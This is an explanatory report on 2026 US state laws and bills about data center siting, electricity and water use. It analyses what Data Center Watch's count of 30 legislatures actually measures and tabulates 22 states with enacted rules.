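# State rules on data center siting, power and water in 2026, and the Data Center Watch count of 30 legislatures

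## What did the Data Center Watch report say about state legislatures?

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data, including those that train and run AI models. The largest use as much electricity as a mid-sized city. American state lawmakers had filed at least 375 bills about data centers by the middle of 2026, more than in the three previous years combined, according to a Washington Post count quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *How The Data Center Backlash Is Growing In U.S. Statehouses* (2026). The bills, only some of which have become law, cover where data centers may be built, who pays for the power lines that serve them and how much water they may use.

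On 21 September 2026, Bloomberg reported new figures from a research group called Data Center Watch. The headline figure was $68 billion, the group's estimate of the value of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between April and June. The figures also included a count of 30 state legislatures, which people often misread as the number that had adopted rules on data centers.

### The wording of the finding

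TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), based on Bloomberg's story and published on 22 September, reported that 30 statehouses had "introduced or adopted" measures on siting, electricity use or water consumption. *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置* (2026), published a day earlier by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) and based on the same story, reported that about 30 state legislatures had "proposed or passed" rules on siting, electricity, water and similar matters. Bloomberg's story very likely also joined two such verbs with "or", since both articles did.

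The group's own wording is looser still. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), a newsletter sent three days after the story, reports that states "considered or adopted" measures on data centers. It contains neither the figure of 30 nor a list of states.

So everything turns on the "or". A state gets into the count if its legislature passed a law, and it also gets in if one member filed a bill that never reached a vote. Take Illinois and South Dakota. Illinois lawmakers had the POWER Act before them, a bill on data centers' energy and water use, and Thorsberg (2026), in *Illinois Fails to Pass Landmark Act Requiring ‘Responsible’ Data Center Energy*, reported in early June that it had failed. In South Dakota, Governor Larry Rhoden signed two bills by late March, SB 135 and HB 1038, which require large data centers to cover infrastructure costs, as Data Center Watch noted at the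 time. Under "introduced or adopted", each state can add one to the total, but only the South Dakota bills have any legal force. (No public list of the 30 has surfaced, so it is hard for anyone who has not bought the report to check whether either state is on it.)

"30 adopted" is also hard to reconcile with what other trackers found. According to LexisNexis' *Data centers become public enemy no 1 for some states*, lawmakers in at least 39 states had introduced bills with "data center" in the title or summary by 15 May 2026, and ten of those states had enacted one. To reach 30 by the end of June, another 20 states would have had to enact one in about six weeks, when many legislatures were ending their sessions.

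It is unclear why a count of states that introduced *or* adopted something would stop at 30 if bills had appeared in 39 states by mid-May. The reason may be that the 30 covers only siting, electricity and water, which would leave out a state whose only bill concerned tax breaks, or that it covers only the three months from April to June. Trackers differ a good deal on such choices. For 2025, Latitude Media's *State capitols are catching up to the data center boom* (2026) counted 151 bills in 31 states, including only bills with data centers as their main subject. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, counted more than 200 bills across all 50 states. Latitude's 31 is close to Data Center Watch's 30, and it includes every state where a bill on the subject was introduced, whether or not any passed.

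The word "legislatures" may be too narrow, because Data Center Watch's briefing grouped legislation, executive orders and regulatory directives together as ways states had acted. If the count of 30 is based on the same material, it may include some states because of action by a governor or regulator. The safest paraphrase is that in about 30 states, lawmakers or other state officials had at least proposed a measure on siting, power or water.

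### Who did the counting

Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, an American AI security company. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) notes that 10a Labs funds the project. Built In's company profile, *10a Labs*, lists 28 employees and describes the business as intelligence collection and investigative research for AI start-ups, some of the largest American corporations and technology leaders.

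Data Center Watch mainly studies local opposition and began covering state law later. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered May 2024 to March 2025. The researchers built a database from local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. They looked at the 28 states where Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft had projects of more than 50 megawatts (MW) in planning or development. A megawatt is a unit of power, and the figure here refers to the most a facility draws at one time.

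Data Center Watch's first report called a project "blocked" if local authorities refused it or the developer withdrew it in response to local opposition. It called a project "delayed" if it was no longer on its original timetable but the developer was still seeking approval. The report listed state and local regulation as a topic for future research.

Neither the September briefing nor the free summary of the previous quarter's findings has a comparable definition of a state "measure". The earlier summary, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, does show what the group tends to count. It reports more than 300 state bills filed in the first six weeks of the year, and proposals in 14 states for a statewide moratorium, a temporary halt to accepting or approving applications for new data centers. Both figures count proposals, which makes it more likely that the count of 30 legislatures also mostly measures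 activity.

The second-quarter report, which Data Center Watch sells, may include the full method. The group has sold earlier reports in two forms. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* offered an eight-slide deck and a 36-page analysis priced on request.

Data Center Watch calls its work objective and nonpartisan, and it draws on public records that others can check. But its product is a warning about political risk, and counting bills and laws together makes that risk look larger. The combined count is still useful to developers choosing a site in 2026, because a large data center takes years to plan and build, and a bill that failed this year may pass next year. It gives them a reasonable idea of where the rules might change, though it doesn't show which states have already changed them.

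### Why data centers need land, power and water

Most of what states are trying to regulate follows from the buildings' physical needs. According to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a memo by that legislature's staff, servers use more than half of a data center's electricity. A somewhat smaller share goes to cooling them, which is necessary because nearly all the power that enters a computer leaves it as heat.

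The memo uses a common definition of a "hyperscale" data center as one that draws at least 100 MW, roughly the demand of 80,000 American households. The United States has about 600 of them, more than half the world's total.

A single customer of that size typically needs far more electricity than the local grid has to spare. The utility may have to build substations and transmission lines, and somebody has to buy or build power plants to supply them. Many developers add gas turbines on their own site, which engineers call "behind-the-meter" generation. If the utility spreads the cost of new equipment among all its customers, households pay part of it through their bills. Much of the argument in state capitols is about the people who pay utility bills, usually called ratepayers.

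Many data center cooling systems remove heat by evaporating water, which does not return to the river or aquifer it came from. Operators have promoted closed-loop designs, which recirculate the same water. TechSpot reported that, according to critics, even efficient systems can strain local supplies if a campus is large enough.

Land use is another concern. One project in Data Center Watch's first report, in Midlothian, Virginia, was planned to have 300 MW of capacity and about 1.5 million square feet of floor space. Neighbors objected to noise, traffic and environmental damage.

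Supporters say data centers bring growth, jobs and a larger tax base, while opponents dispute those benefits and say data centers burden grids, water and household bills. A policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a research center in New York State, describes federal, state and local governments as trying to balance the two.

State proposals differ in how large a data center must be before they apply. Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the cloud* (2026), a survey of proposed state restrictions, lists thresholds of 50 MW in South Dakota, 20 MW in New York, 5 MW in South Carolina and 1 MW in Virginia. A tally of states counts all of these the same way, although a 1 MW rule would cover many ordinary data centers that a 50 MW rule would not.

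### Who decides what

No single authority approves a data center, as the Midlothian project shows. Powhatan County's governing board had to approve the land use, and did so by three votes to two in October 2024. The utility, Dominion Energy, would still have to build a new substation and power lines to supply the site with electricity. Data Center Watch warned that this could bring a second round of delay and opposition.

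Cities and counties generally control zoning and building permits, and often local water service. Data Center Watch pointed out that local authorities make most permitting decisions, so even a White House that supports data centers can do little about a local refusal. But local governments get these powers from the state, and a legislature can widen, narrow or, in many cases, override them.

Utilities plan and build the grid connection. In most of the country, a state utility commission decides what a privately owned utility may charge for it by approving a tariff, which is a schedule of prices and conditions for a class of customers. Utilities owned by cities or by their customers mostly set their own prices. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) describes a growing interest in separate tariffs for "large loads", meaning single customers above a certain size, to stop the cost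 of connecting a data center from shifting to unrelated customers. In a May 2026 briefing, NCSL (2026) found that state definitions of a large load started anywhere from 20 MW to 100 MW.

The legislature can set rules for all of these bodies. It can order a commission to create such a tariff, require operators to report their water use, grant or repeal a tax break, or define counties' zoning powers. Columbia Center on Global Energy Policy's *Data centers and their energy use* describes state policymakers as "on the front lines" because states regulate electricity rates, promote economic development and have authority over many environmental and resource questions.

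Congress has so far respected that division. According to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026), the US House passed a bill that would force state regulators to *consider* making data centers cover the cost of the electricity they use. A state could still decline to impose that requirement.

### Bills, laws and executive orders

A bill has no legal force when a legislator introduces it. It usually goes to a committee first, and many bills die there. Both chambers must then pass the same text by a majority vote (Nebraska has only one chamber). The governor can then sign or veto the bill, and in most states it also becomes law if the governor does nothing for a set number of days. The legislature can override a veto, usually only with a supermajority. A bill still unfinished at the end of the session generally dies, though some states carry bills over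 from the first year of a two-year session to the second.

"Passed" can also mislead, because a bill can pass the legislature without becoming law. In April 2026, Maine's legislature approved LD 307, a bill to freeze approvals for new data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027, but it did not become law. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for one project with strong community support.

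New York reached a similar stage on 4 June, when its legislature passed Assembly Bill 11560 and Senate Bill 10642, a one-year halt to state permits for data centers with a peak demand above 20 MW. A memo from the North Dakota Legislature (2026) noted that New York would be first in the nation "if signed by the Governor". Fortune (2026) wrote in mid-June that the state had "recently passed legislation" to pause large data center permits. That was accurate, but a hurried reader would have thought the halt was already law, when the bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision.

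New York did begin a statewide pause that summer, by executive order. An executive order is a governor's instruction, mostly to state agencies, and must rest on powers the governor already has under the constitution or existing law. According to Brookings, New York's order directs the Department of Environmental Conservation to identify "potential regulatory, policy, and guidance ..." on data centers during the pause. An executive order needs no vote and can take effect within days. It is also easier to undo than a law, since a later governor can usually withdraw it without the legislature.

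Texas Governor Greg Abbott also acted by order. By early August he had ordered a statewide pause on new data center connections to the grid, pending an audit by ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid. Data Center Watch cites both governors' actions in the same September briefing that describes states as having "considered or adopted" measures.

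## Which states have passed such rules?

Between January 2025 and early December 2026, at least 22 states passed a law on where data centers may be built, how they get their power or how they use water. Sixteen of them did so in 2026. Both totals depend on what counts as a rule, and stricter or looser definitions give anywhere from 13 states to the high twenties.

### The first half of 2026

The fullest public list of the year's laws is in ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate YTD26 state-level legislative activity* (2026), an analysis by the financial news service Debtwire. Legislators in 46 states had filed about 200 data center bills by 14 June, and 16 states had enacted at least one: Alabama, Arizona, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Maine, Maryland, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Oregon, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah, Virginia, Washington and West Virginia.

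Those 16 states passed 30 laws, nine of them in Virginia, the world's largest data center market. The count of 30 laws is easy to confuse with the count of 30 legislatures.

ION Analytics classifies ten of the 30 laws as mainly protecting households from higher electricity bills, ten as concerning the grid and energy planning, five as concerning water and the environment, and five as changing tax breaks. The tax laws complicate any check of the Data Center Watch figure, which was about siting, electricity and water. Losing a tax break may deter a developer from building in a state, but it doesn't determine where the building can go or how much water it can use.

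Maine and Oregon drop out of the count for that reason. Maine's LD 713 excludes new data centers from a state business incentive program, Oregon's HB 4084 bars them from a standard property tax exemption, and neither state has another law on the list. Washington and Arizona also cut tax breaks, but each passed a separate law on electricity, so they are among the 14 states that remain.

Indiana is harder to classify. Its one law on the list, HB 1210, requires data centers to reach an agreement with local officials before they can claim state tax incentives. ION Analytics appears to have counted it as a tax law, since the total of five is correct only if Indiana's is included. But the power to withhold agreement gives local officials some leverage over a project they dislike, at least if the developer wants the incentives. I would tentatively call that a weak siting rule, though a stricter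 reader would drop Indiana and get 13.

West Virginia stays in the count because it passed two laws on siting or power, although neither is likely to hinder developers. HB 4983 lets the commerce department certify "high-impact" data centers and microgrid districts, which are areas with their own local power supply. HB 5381 calls for a state energy policy that plans for large new loads. The state's inclusion is therefore not a sign of resistance to data centers.

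### New Jersey and California

New Jersey enacted a data center tariff law in July. Lutz (2026), in *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor*, described a bill to create a separate tariff for new and existing data centers of at least 50 MW. A week later, Howland (2026), in *New Jersey increases transmission oversight in ‘affordability’ push*, reported that Governor Mikie Sherrill had signed it, along with bills on utility profits and transmission projects. readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release urging New York's governor to follow suit, lists the three bills as A796, A2757 and A5188.

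On 27 August, Sherrill signed another law, which requires operators to report their energy and water use to the state's utility regulator twice a year (Nieto-Munoz, 2026, *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*). She ended a $500 million tax credit program for AI companies at the same time, according to *Sherrill’s weak data center reporting is barely better than Murphy’s subsidy* (2026), a hostile account in the local outlet NJTODAY.NET. Ending the tax credit does not affect the count, but the reporting law extends New Jersey's rules to water.

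California acted on 21 September 2026, the day Bloomberg published the Data Center Watch figures. Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven bills at once. Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*, sorted them roughly as follows:

- SB 886, SB 1168 and AB 2383 deal with electricity costs.
- AB 2469 and AB 2619 deal with disclosure of water use.
- AB 1577 adds further reporting requirements.
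- SB 887 ends blanket exemptions from environmental review, which makes it the nearest thing in the package to a siting law.

Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026), which is based on the governor's press release, gives the same seven numbers and adds that the package covers the workforce.

The bills passed largely on party lines. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed them, arguing that more regulation could make California less competitive. When Newsom vetoed a similar water-reporting bill in 2025, he said the state needed to better understand the effects on businesses and consumers, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development*. Local opposition grew after that veto. New Jersey also had a reporting bill vetoed in 2025 and enacted a law in 2026.

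California's laws came too late to count as "adopted" in figures for April to June. At least three of the seven bills were still in committee in mid-June, according to the *Data-center policy tracker*, an automated site that draws on the LegiScan database of bills. But Data Center Watch could still have counted California, like New Jersey, as a state that had introduced such measures.

Adding these two states and removing Maine and Oregon brings the 2026 total back to 16 states. The number of laws changes much more. California alone adds seven, and New Jersey's tariff and reporting laws bring the year's total to at least 39, or 34 without the five tax laws.

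### Laws from 2025

A count for 2026 alone leaves out rules that were already in force. It also underrepresents Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas, whose legislatures don't meet every year and had no regular session in 2026. Texas passed SB 6, one of the country's best-known data center laws, in 2025, and a list that omits it would be of little use to a developer.

Going back to January 2025 adds four fairly clear cases, bringing the count to 20 states. *Data Centers*, NCSL's May 2026 briefing (McWard, 2026), lists Texas's SB 6, Minnesota's HF 16 and Oregon's HB 3546 among the key laws on data centers' power. Oregon had dropped out of the count because its 2026 law was only about taxes, but HB 3546 brings it back in. The fourth state is South Carolina, which passed a law on negotiating electricity rates in 2025, according to the government-relations firm MultiState.

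Kansas and Iowa are less clear cases because their rules work through the tax system. Kansas's SB 98 gives data centers a tax break if they conserve or reuse water. Iowa's HB 976 requires them to report their electricity and backup fuel purchases to the state's revenue department each year. The Columbia Center on Global Energy Policy treated the Kansas law as a water measure and the Iowa law as a disclosure measure, which seems right. If Indiana's conditional tax break counts, these two laws should count as well, which brings the total to 22.

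(Someone who rejects all such conditions would go back to 20. Indiana would survive even then, because the Columbia Center on Global Energy Policy also credits it with a 2025 law on favorable zoning and faster permits for data centers.)

Ohio is the only state excluded because the evidence is thin, and including it would bring the count to 23. MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* lists Ohio, along with California and Utah, as having enacted a law on large loads by April 2026. Neither McWard nor the Columbia Center on Global Energy Policy includes Ohio among their examples of 2025 power laws. Without a bill number, it is hard to tell whether the law is specifically about data centers.

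### The 22 states

"Siting" here includes zoning, environmental review, permits, and duties toward local officials or neighbors when a project is planned. "Power" includes prices, grid planning and energy reporting. The dates are when each law was enacted, and some laws took effect later. Idaho's HB 895, for instance, became law in early April 2026 and applies from 1 July, according to the Western States Water Council's *Data Centers*.

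| State | Main laws | Date | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | SB 270 | April 2026 | Power |
| Arizona | HB 2756 | 4 June 2026 | Power |
| California | SB 886, SB 887, SB 1168, AB 1577, AB 2383, AB 2469, AB 2619 | 21 September 2026 | Siting, power, water |
| Florida | SB 484 | May 2026 | Siting, power; also environmental standards |
| Idaho | HB 895, HB 911 | Early April 2026 | Power, water |
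| Indiana | HB 1210 | March 2026 | Siting, as a condition of a tax break |
| Iowa | HB 976 | 2025 | Power, through a report to the revenue department |
| Kansas | SB 98 | April 2025 | Water, as a condition of a tax break |
| Maryland | SB 937; Utility RELIEF Act | 2025; May 2026 | Power |
| Minnesota | HF 16 | 2025 | Power, water |
| Nebraska | LB 1010, LB 1261 | 14 April 2026 | Siting, power |
| New Jersey | Tariff law; reporting law | Early July 2026; 27 August 2026 | Power, water |
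| Oklahoma | HB 2992 | 11 May 2026 | Siting, power |
| Oregon | HB 3546 | 2025 | Power |
| South Carolina | Rate negotiation law | 2025 | Power |
| South Dakota | SB 135, HB 1038 | March 2026 | Siting, power |
| Tennessee | SB 2128 / HB 1847 | May 2026 | Power |
| Texas | SB 6 | 2025 | Power |
| Utah | SB 132; HB 76 | 2025; March 2026 | Power, water |
| Virginia | Nine laws, including SB 253 / HB 1393, HB 153 / SB 94 and HB 496 / SB 553 | By 14 June 2026 | Siting, power, water |
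| Washington | SB 5982 | Late March 2026 | Power |
| West Virginia | HB 2014; HB 4983, HB 5381 | 2025; March 2026 | Siting, power |

Twenty of the 22 states have a law that touches on power. Only eight have one on siting, even under this broad definition, and seven clearly have one on water. Florida might be an eighth for water, depending on how one reads its environmental provisions. State regulation of data centers is therefore mostly about who pays for electricity and how the grid will handle the demand.

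Some of the laws listed under siting have only minor siting provisions. Oklahoma's law is mainly about electricity prices, but it counts because it requires a large customer that buys land to notify the county and adjacent owners. Nebraska's LB 1010 counts because it requires an agreement with affected communities. Both details come from *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a survey that North Dakota legislative staff prepared in July.

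### Bills that had not become law

Illinois was the most likely late addition, but it did not pass its bill, the POWER Act. After the bill failed in the spring, supporters hoped to pass it in the fall veto session, a short sitting in which legislators take up the governor's vetoes and other unfinished business. Doughterty (2026), in *Data center inaction*, reported on 2 December that negotiations had broken down and would continue after the session. Senator Ram Villivalam, one of the bill's sponsors, also has a narrower bill that environmental advocates call "skinny". According to Gopal (2026), in *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*, the POWER Act's last chance is the lame duck session in January 2027, before newly elected members take their seats.

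Delaware, which isn't among the 22, got further than Illinois with a smaller bill. Its legislature passed SB 312 on 24 June, and the bill was before the governor in July. It would bar state and local bodies from signing nondisclosure agreements that keep information about large data center projects from the public. If signed, it would give Delaware a data center law, though whether a rule on secrecy agreements counts as a "siting" rule is debatable.

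In four other states, the last recorded steps fall well short of a law:

- **North Carolina.** The Senate's rules committee received S730, the Ratepayer Protection Act, on 8 June.
- **Pennsylvania.** HB 2359 reached the Senate Finance Committee on 10 July. It would attach transparency conditions to a sales tax exemption, so it is partly a tax bill. The state's two-year session ended on 30 November, and any bill that had not passed by then is dead.
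- **Michigan.** Bills to require community benefit agreements (HB 6137 and SB 1050) and to ban nondisclosure agreements (SB 1049) had been introduced by July.
- **Ohio.** HB 695, on nondisclosure agreements, went to a House committee in February. HB 646 would create a commission to study data centers.

Ohio's study bill had not passed as of 10 June. The *Data-center policy tracker* lists its status on that date as "informally passed", which in Ohio procedure means the chamber skipped the bill for the day and left it on the calendar.

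The state total could rise by one if one of these bills has become law since its last recorded step, though Pennsylvania's bill would raise the same question as Indiana's.

### Why the trackers disagree

Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 47 enacted bills or adopted resolutions by the end of July. That is 17 more than ION Analytics had found six weeks earlier, and laws passed in between explain only a little of the difference. Bernard, who tracks data center bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group, also used broader criteria in at least two ways.

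The count depends on whether it includes resolutions and when it starts. A legislature can adopt a resolution to state an opinion or ask for a study, and it usually binds nobody outside the government. Bernard counted "2026 legislatures", and some of those sessions began at the start of 2025. The 47 therefore include Kansas's SB 98, signed in April 2025, which a tracker starting on 1 January 2026 would miss.

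In Bernard's breakdown, 16 of the 47 laws imposed new regulations on data centers, nine cut existing incentives, and 12 involved collecting data or ordering a study or report. (These 16 laws are unrelated to ION Analytics' 16 states.) By that breakdown, about a third of the laws that had passed regulated data centers directly. The share looks higher in ION Analytics' figures, where 25 of 30 laws are about something other than taxes, but those 25 include planning exercises and task forces.

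Bernard dates both laws that increased incentives to April 2025 and links one of them to West Virginia's HB 4983. But that bill is from the 2026 session, and ION Analytics dates it to March 2026. Bernard may have meant HB 2014, the 2025 law that set up the state's data center program.

Companion bills cause more double counting than anything else. Legislators often file the same text in both chambers under two bill numbers. ION Analytics found that 38 enacted bills amounted to 30 laws, and Virginia accounts for most of the difference, with 15 bills and nine laws. One law can also look like two when lists cite different bill numbers. For Tennessee, ION Analytics lists SB 2128 and the North Dakota Legislature lists HB 1847. Both reportedly make data centers pay the full cost of the infrastructure that serves them, so they are almost certainly the same law.

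California's SB 57, signed in 2025, directs the state utility commission to study how data centers affect ratepayers, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *Legislation to Protect California Ratepayers from Paying for Data Centers’ Energy Costs*. The Columbia Center on Global Energy Policy counted it and a similar New Jersey law among at least six ratepayer protection laws passed that year. SB 57 required only a study, so it gave California households no protection until the 2026 laws.

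The count also depends on the search terms. ION Analytics' dates indicate that at least 12 states had passed such rules by 15 May, compared with the ten that LexisNexis found by searching titles and summaries. A law on "large loads" or on electricity rates in general can apply to data centers without naming them in its title.

A broad search, by contrast, can include unrelated bills. The *Data-center policy tracker* lists 995 "data center" bills in 48 states, about five times ION Analytics' figure. One of them is California's SB 58, whose title is about hydrogen sulfide in the air. Bills can also change subject as they move through a legislature. CBPP, a research institute in Washington, describes a North Carolina bill that began as a repeal of data center subsidies and became a repeal of property tax exemptions for solar energy.

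The figures for 2025 are no tidier:

- The Columbia Center on Global Energy Policy found more than 190 bills in the first 11 months of the year, of which more than two dozen became law. At least nine of those offered tax breaks or other inducements to build.
- MultiState's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Elections and 2026 State Partisan Control* (2025) gives 238 bills across all 50 states, with over 40 enacted in 21 states.
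- By March 2026 MultiState had raised its own total to 267 bills, but in "over 40 states".
- An earlier set of slides by McWard counted only bills on energy use, and found just over 70 in 23 states.

These numbers all appear to be correct. Readers most want the number of *enacted* laws, which for 2025 ranges from about 25 to over 40, depending on the source.

A count of proposals can easily reach about 30 states. LexisNexis had already counted bills in 30 states by the start of February 2026. ASA's *Data Centers* (2026), a summary by a trade association for construction subcontractors, says that by late summer legislation in "more than 30 states" had addressed power, water, taxes and other issues. Its list of 15 states that had considered moratoriums or major restrictions includes New Hampshire, where the moratorium bill died without a floor vote.

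It is much harder to reach 30 by counting laws. Counting every data center law since January 2025, including tax breaks, adds five states to the 22: Maine, Ohio (according to MultiState), Arkansas and Kentucky, which extended or increased tax exemptions, and Massachusetts, which McWard lists as adopting a new incentive in 2025. That makes 27. The true figure may be a little higher, since nobody claims that the lists of 2025 tax laws are complete. But several of these laws were meant to attract data centers, so they would be odd evidence of a backlash.

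### Adding the governors

Including governors' actions also raises the total. ION Analytics counted them separately from laws and found that seven governors had acted by 14 June, four Democrats (Illinois, Maine, New Jersey and Pennsylvania) and three Republicans (Ohio, Utah and Wyoming). The governors of New York and Texas followed with their pauses that summer.

These actions vary widely in strength. Maine's order of 29 April set up a 15-person advisory council. Wyoming's of 3 June gave state agencies eight principles to follow. Illinois's governor announced a two-year pause in tax incentives, and Ohio's governor told the state's tax credit authority to stop taking new exemption requests while legislators studied the matter. Pennsylvania's standards of 27 May apply to developers who want state support, faster permits or a tax exemption, so other developers can presumably ignore them.

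In New Jersey, Sherrill announced a framework on 27 May under which data centers would pay for their own grid upgrades and report their energy and water use. Because this was only an announcement, ION Analytics was right to leave New Jersey out of its 16 states. The tariff law in July and the reporting law in August then gave much of the framework legal force.

The Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reported New York's pause on 14 July, the day Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order applies above 50 MW, compared with 20 MW in the legislature's June bill, according to the North Dakota Legislature. The order alone doesn't put New York among the 22 states. Vermont's legislature also passed a moratorium bill, but the governor vetoed it, so Vermont isn't among the 22 either.

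Governors have acted in six states that have no law of the kind in the table: Illinois, Maine, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wyoming. Adding them to the 22 gives 28, and including Arkansas, Kentucky and Massachusetts, which have tax-only laws, brings the total to 31. That total supports the claim that about 30 states have done something about data centers, but none of these counts shows that 30 legislatures have adopted rules on siting, power or water.

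## What do state rules say about where a data center may be built?

Almost no state has a map of where data centers may go. The developer picks a site, and a city or county board usually decides whether to allow it. State law mostly sets out what that board, or a state agency, must review or require first.

Two South Carolina bills, S. 867 and S. 902, came closest to specifying where data centers may be built. *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* (Thompson and Richesin, 2026) says the bills would sort data centers into three tiers by power use and restrict them to areas that can handle their demands. Neither had been enacted by mid-June. Colorado legislators negotiated over a compromise that would have regulated data centers' locations, but it failed in the last days of the 2026 session, according to *Both Colorado data center bills rejected in final days* (Kiowa County Press,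 2026).

Virginia has one rule tied to a mapped area. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes a budget amendment that restricts which cooling systems new data centers in the Eastern Virginia Groundwater Management Area can use if they apply for an air permit after 1 January 2027. Developers can still build there if they meet this condition.

### Virginia's site assessment

Virginia's HB 153 and its companion SB 94 became law in 2026. Their text, *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) in the Code of Virginia, covers any new facility that the applicant expects to draw 100 MW or more from its electric utility.

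A developer triggers the assessment by applying for a rezoning, a special exception or a special use permit. Developers need these only when the existing zoning doesn't automatically allow a project, so a data center on land where it does would seem to avoid the requirement. A campus that generates much of its own power might also avoid it, since only electricity from the utility counts toward the threshold.

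Before approving the application, the city or county must make the developer study how the facility would sound at homes and schools within 500 feet of the property line. It may also ask about effects on water, farmland, parks, registered historic sites and forest on the site or adjoining land. ION Analytics summarized the law as requiring assessments of noise, water and environmental impacts, but only the noise study is mandatory.

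The locality must also get a form from the utility listing the substations that would serve the site and the transmission voltage it would need. A board can then see early whether approving the buildings is likely to bring new power lines.

Local officials then compare the developer's study with their noise ordinance, zoning rules and comprehensive plan, which sets out how the community wants its land used. The law itself sets no decibel limit and doesn't require an independent expert to check the study.

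A bad result does not by itself stop a project. If the study predicts 60 decibels at a nearby school and the county's ordinance allows 55, the board has an obvious reason to refuse the project or insist on quieter equipment. In a county with no noise ordinance, 60 decibels would break no rule. The board could approve or refuse the project, because the law leaves local zoning power unchanged. The study gives the board evidence, which could help if a developer challenges a refusal in court.

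The 500 feet is the distance within which the developer must study noise. It is not a setback, meaning a minimum distance between a building and its neighbors, so Virginia's law would allow a data center much closer to a house if local rules did. The law also doesn't require anyone to study the noise at a house 600 feet away. *Data center site selection strategy update* (Prisco, 2026), a law firm's alert to developers, describes HB 153 as creating a permit for facilities of this size. HB 153 creates no such permit, and the locality still grants permission.

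The law also exempts an expansion of an approved site by less than 100 MW. (The text doesn't address a developer who expands in several such steps.)

Virginia's HB 507, also enacted in 2026, works through state permits instead. Data centers keep backup generators, usually diesel, and large sets of them generally need an air permit. ION Analytics reports that HB 507 sets emission standards for new data center air permits. County approval can't replace an air permit, so a project the county has approved could still be blocked, though changing the generators would probably be easier than changing the site.

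### Environmental review in California

California's environmental review law, CEQA, requires public agencies to study a project's likely effects before approving it and to reduce serious harm where feasible. An exemption lets a project skip that study, and a blanket exemption would excuse all data centers, whatever the site.

California's September 2026 laws rule out such exemptions from environmental review for data centers. This changes how projects are approved more than where they can be built. An agency that finds serious harm can still approve a project if it explains in writing why the benefits outweigh the harm. But the review takes time, produces a public record and gives opponents something to challenge.

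The package's other siting provision limits which data centers can have those challenges resolved faster. Opponents of a project often sue on the ground that the agency's review was inadequate, and a slow case can delay a project for years. California offers some projects streamlined judicial review, which puts such suits on a faster timetable. According to Xinhua, a data center that wants this must now show that it won't shift costs to other ratepayers and that it meets state standards for energy, water and fuel consumption. A developer who can't show this may still build, but without the faster timetable.

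### North Carolina's SB 730

A North Carolina bill, SB 730, would require a noise study very similar to Virginia's. The state House passed an amended version by 69 votes to 44 on 3 June 2026 and returned it to the Senate. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear powered-data center legislation advances in N.C. House* (2026) reported on 29 June that the bill was awaiting action there, its last reported status.

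According to an analysis by the North Carolina General Assembly's nonpartisan staff, the state's text would require a developer seeking a rezoning, special exception or special use permit to study noise at homes and schools within 500 feet of the property line. Virginia's text covers the same three types of request and uses the same distance, so North Carolina's drafters very likely worked from it.

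The bill also goes further than Virginia's law in other ways. It would require closed-loop cooling at large data centers and bar local governments from offering them incentives such as property tax breaks, according to WHQR's *NC House advances bill addressing data center development, mandating new nuclear plant* (2026). A news digest, *Mid-day Briefing* (2026), describes the bill as restricting where data centers can be built, but the siting provision that opens the staff analysis requires a study and does not list forbidden places.

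Much of the fight over SB 730 is about power plants. The bill would stop the utility Duke Energy from retiring coal or gas plants until it had a permit to build a nuclear plant, which helps explain why environmental groups oppose a bill that regulates data centers. CleanAIRE NC's *Senate Bill 730 Could Raise Costs for Customers and Weaken Oversight* calls the bill's data center rules "superficial concessions" and says the bill would lock in fossil fuels.

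### Pennsylvania: from reward to requirement

Pennsylvania has the most detailed standards of any state discussed here, and their nature changed within three months. Governor Josh Shapiro announced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) plan on 3 February 2026 and released the full standards on 27 May. The standards were voluntary at that point, and developers had to meet them only to get state support such as faster permits and tax breaks.

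Pennsylvania DCED's *The Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*, published by the state's economic development department, lists the commitments under four headings:

- **Energy.** The developer must build, bring or buy new generating capacity to match its demand, and pay every grid cost the project causes.
- **Community engagement.** It must name the company that will occupy the site, notify affected local governments, hold public meetings and consult local leaders while the location and design can still change.
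- **Jobs and local benefits.** It must invest at least $250 million, create 200 construction jobs and 50 permanent ones, and negotiate in good faith over a community benefit agreement.
- **Environment.** It must obtain a recognized efficiency certification and use batteries or low-emission generators for backup.

Under the third heading, the benefit agreement is supposed to cover noise and lighting studies, traffic, landscaping and help for local emergency services, but the local government can waive any of these. The standards set no noise limit or minimum distance from homes. A project in the watershed of one of the state's cleanest streams must commit to working with conservation bodies to monitor and reduce the damage. GRID otherwise makes little distinction between locations.

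Shapiro also wanted the legislature to write GRID into law. In June the House voted 134 to 68 for HB 2650, which would have made the sales tax exemption depend on GRID, The Allegheny Front reported. The Senate did not vote on the bill. When Shapiro signed his executive order in August, he said this had left him "no other option" but to act alone and put in place "the strictest guardrails in the nation", according to a transcript from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office. New York had already paused large projects by then, so "strictest" makes more sense as a comparison with states still approving them.

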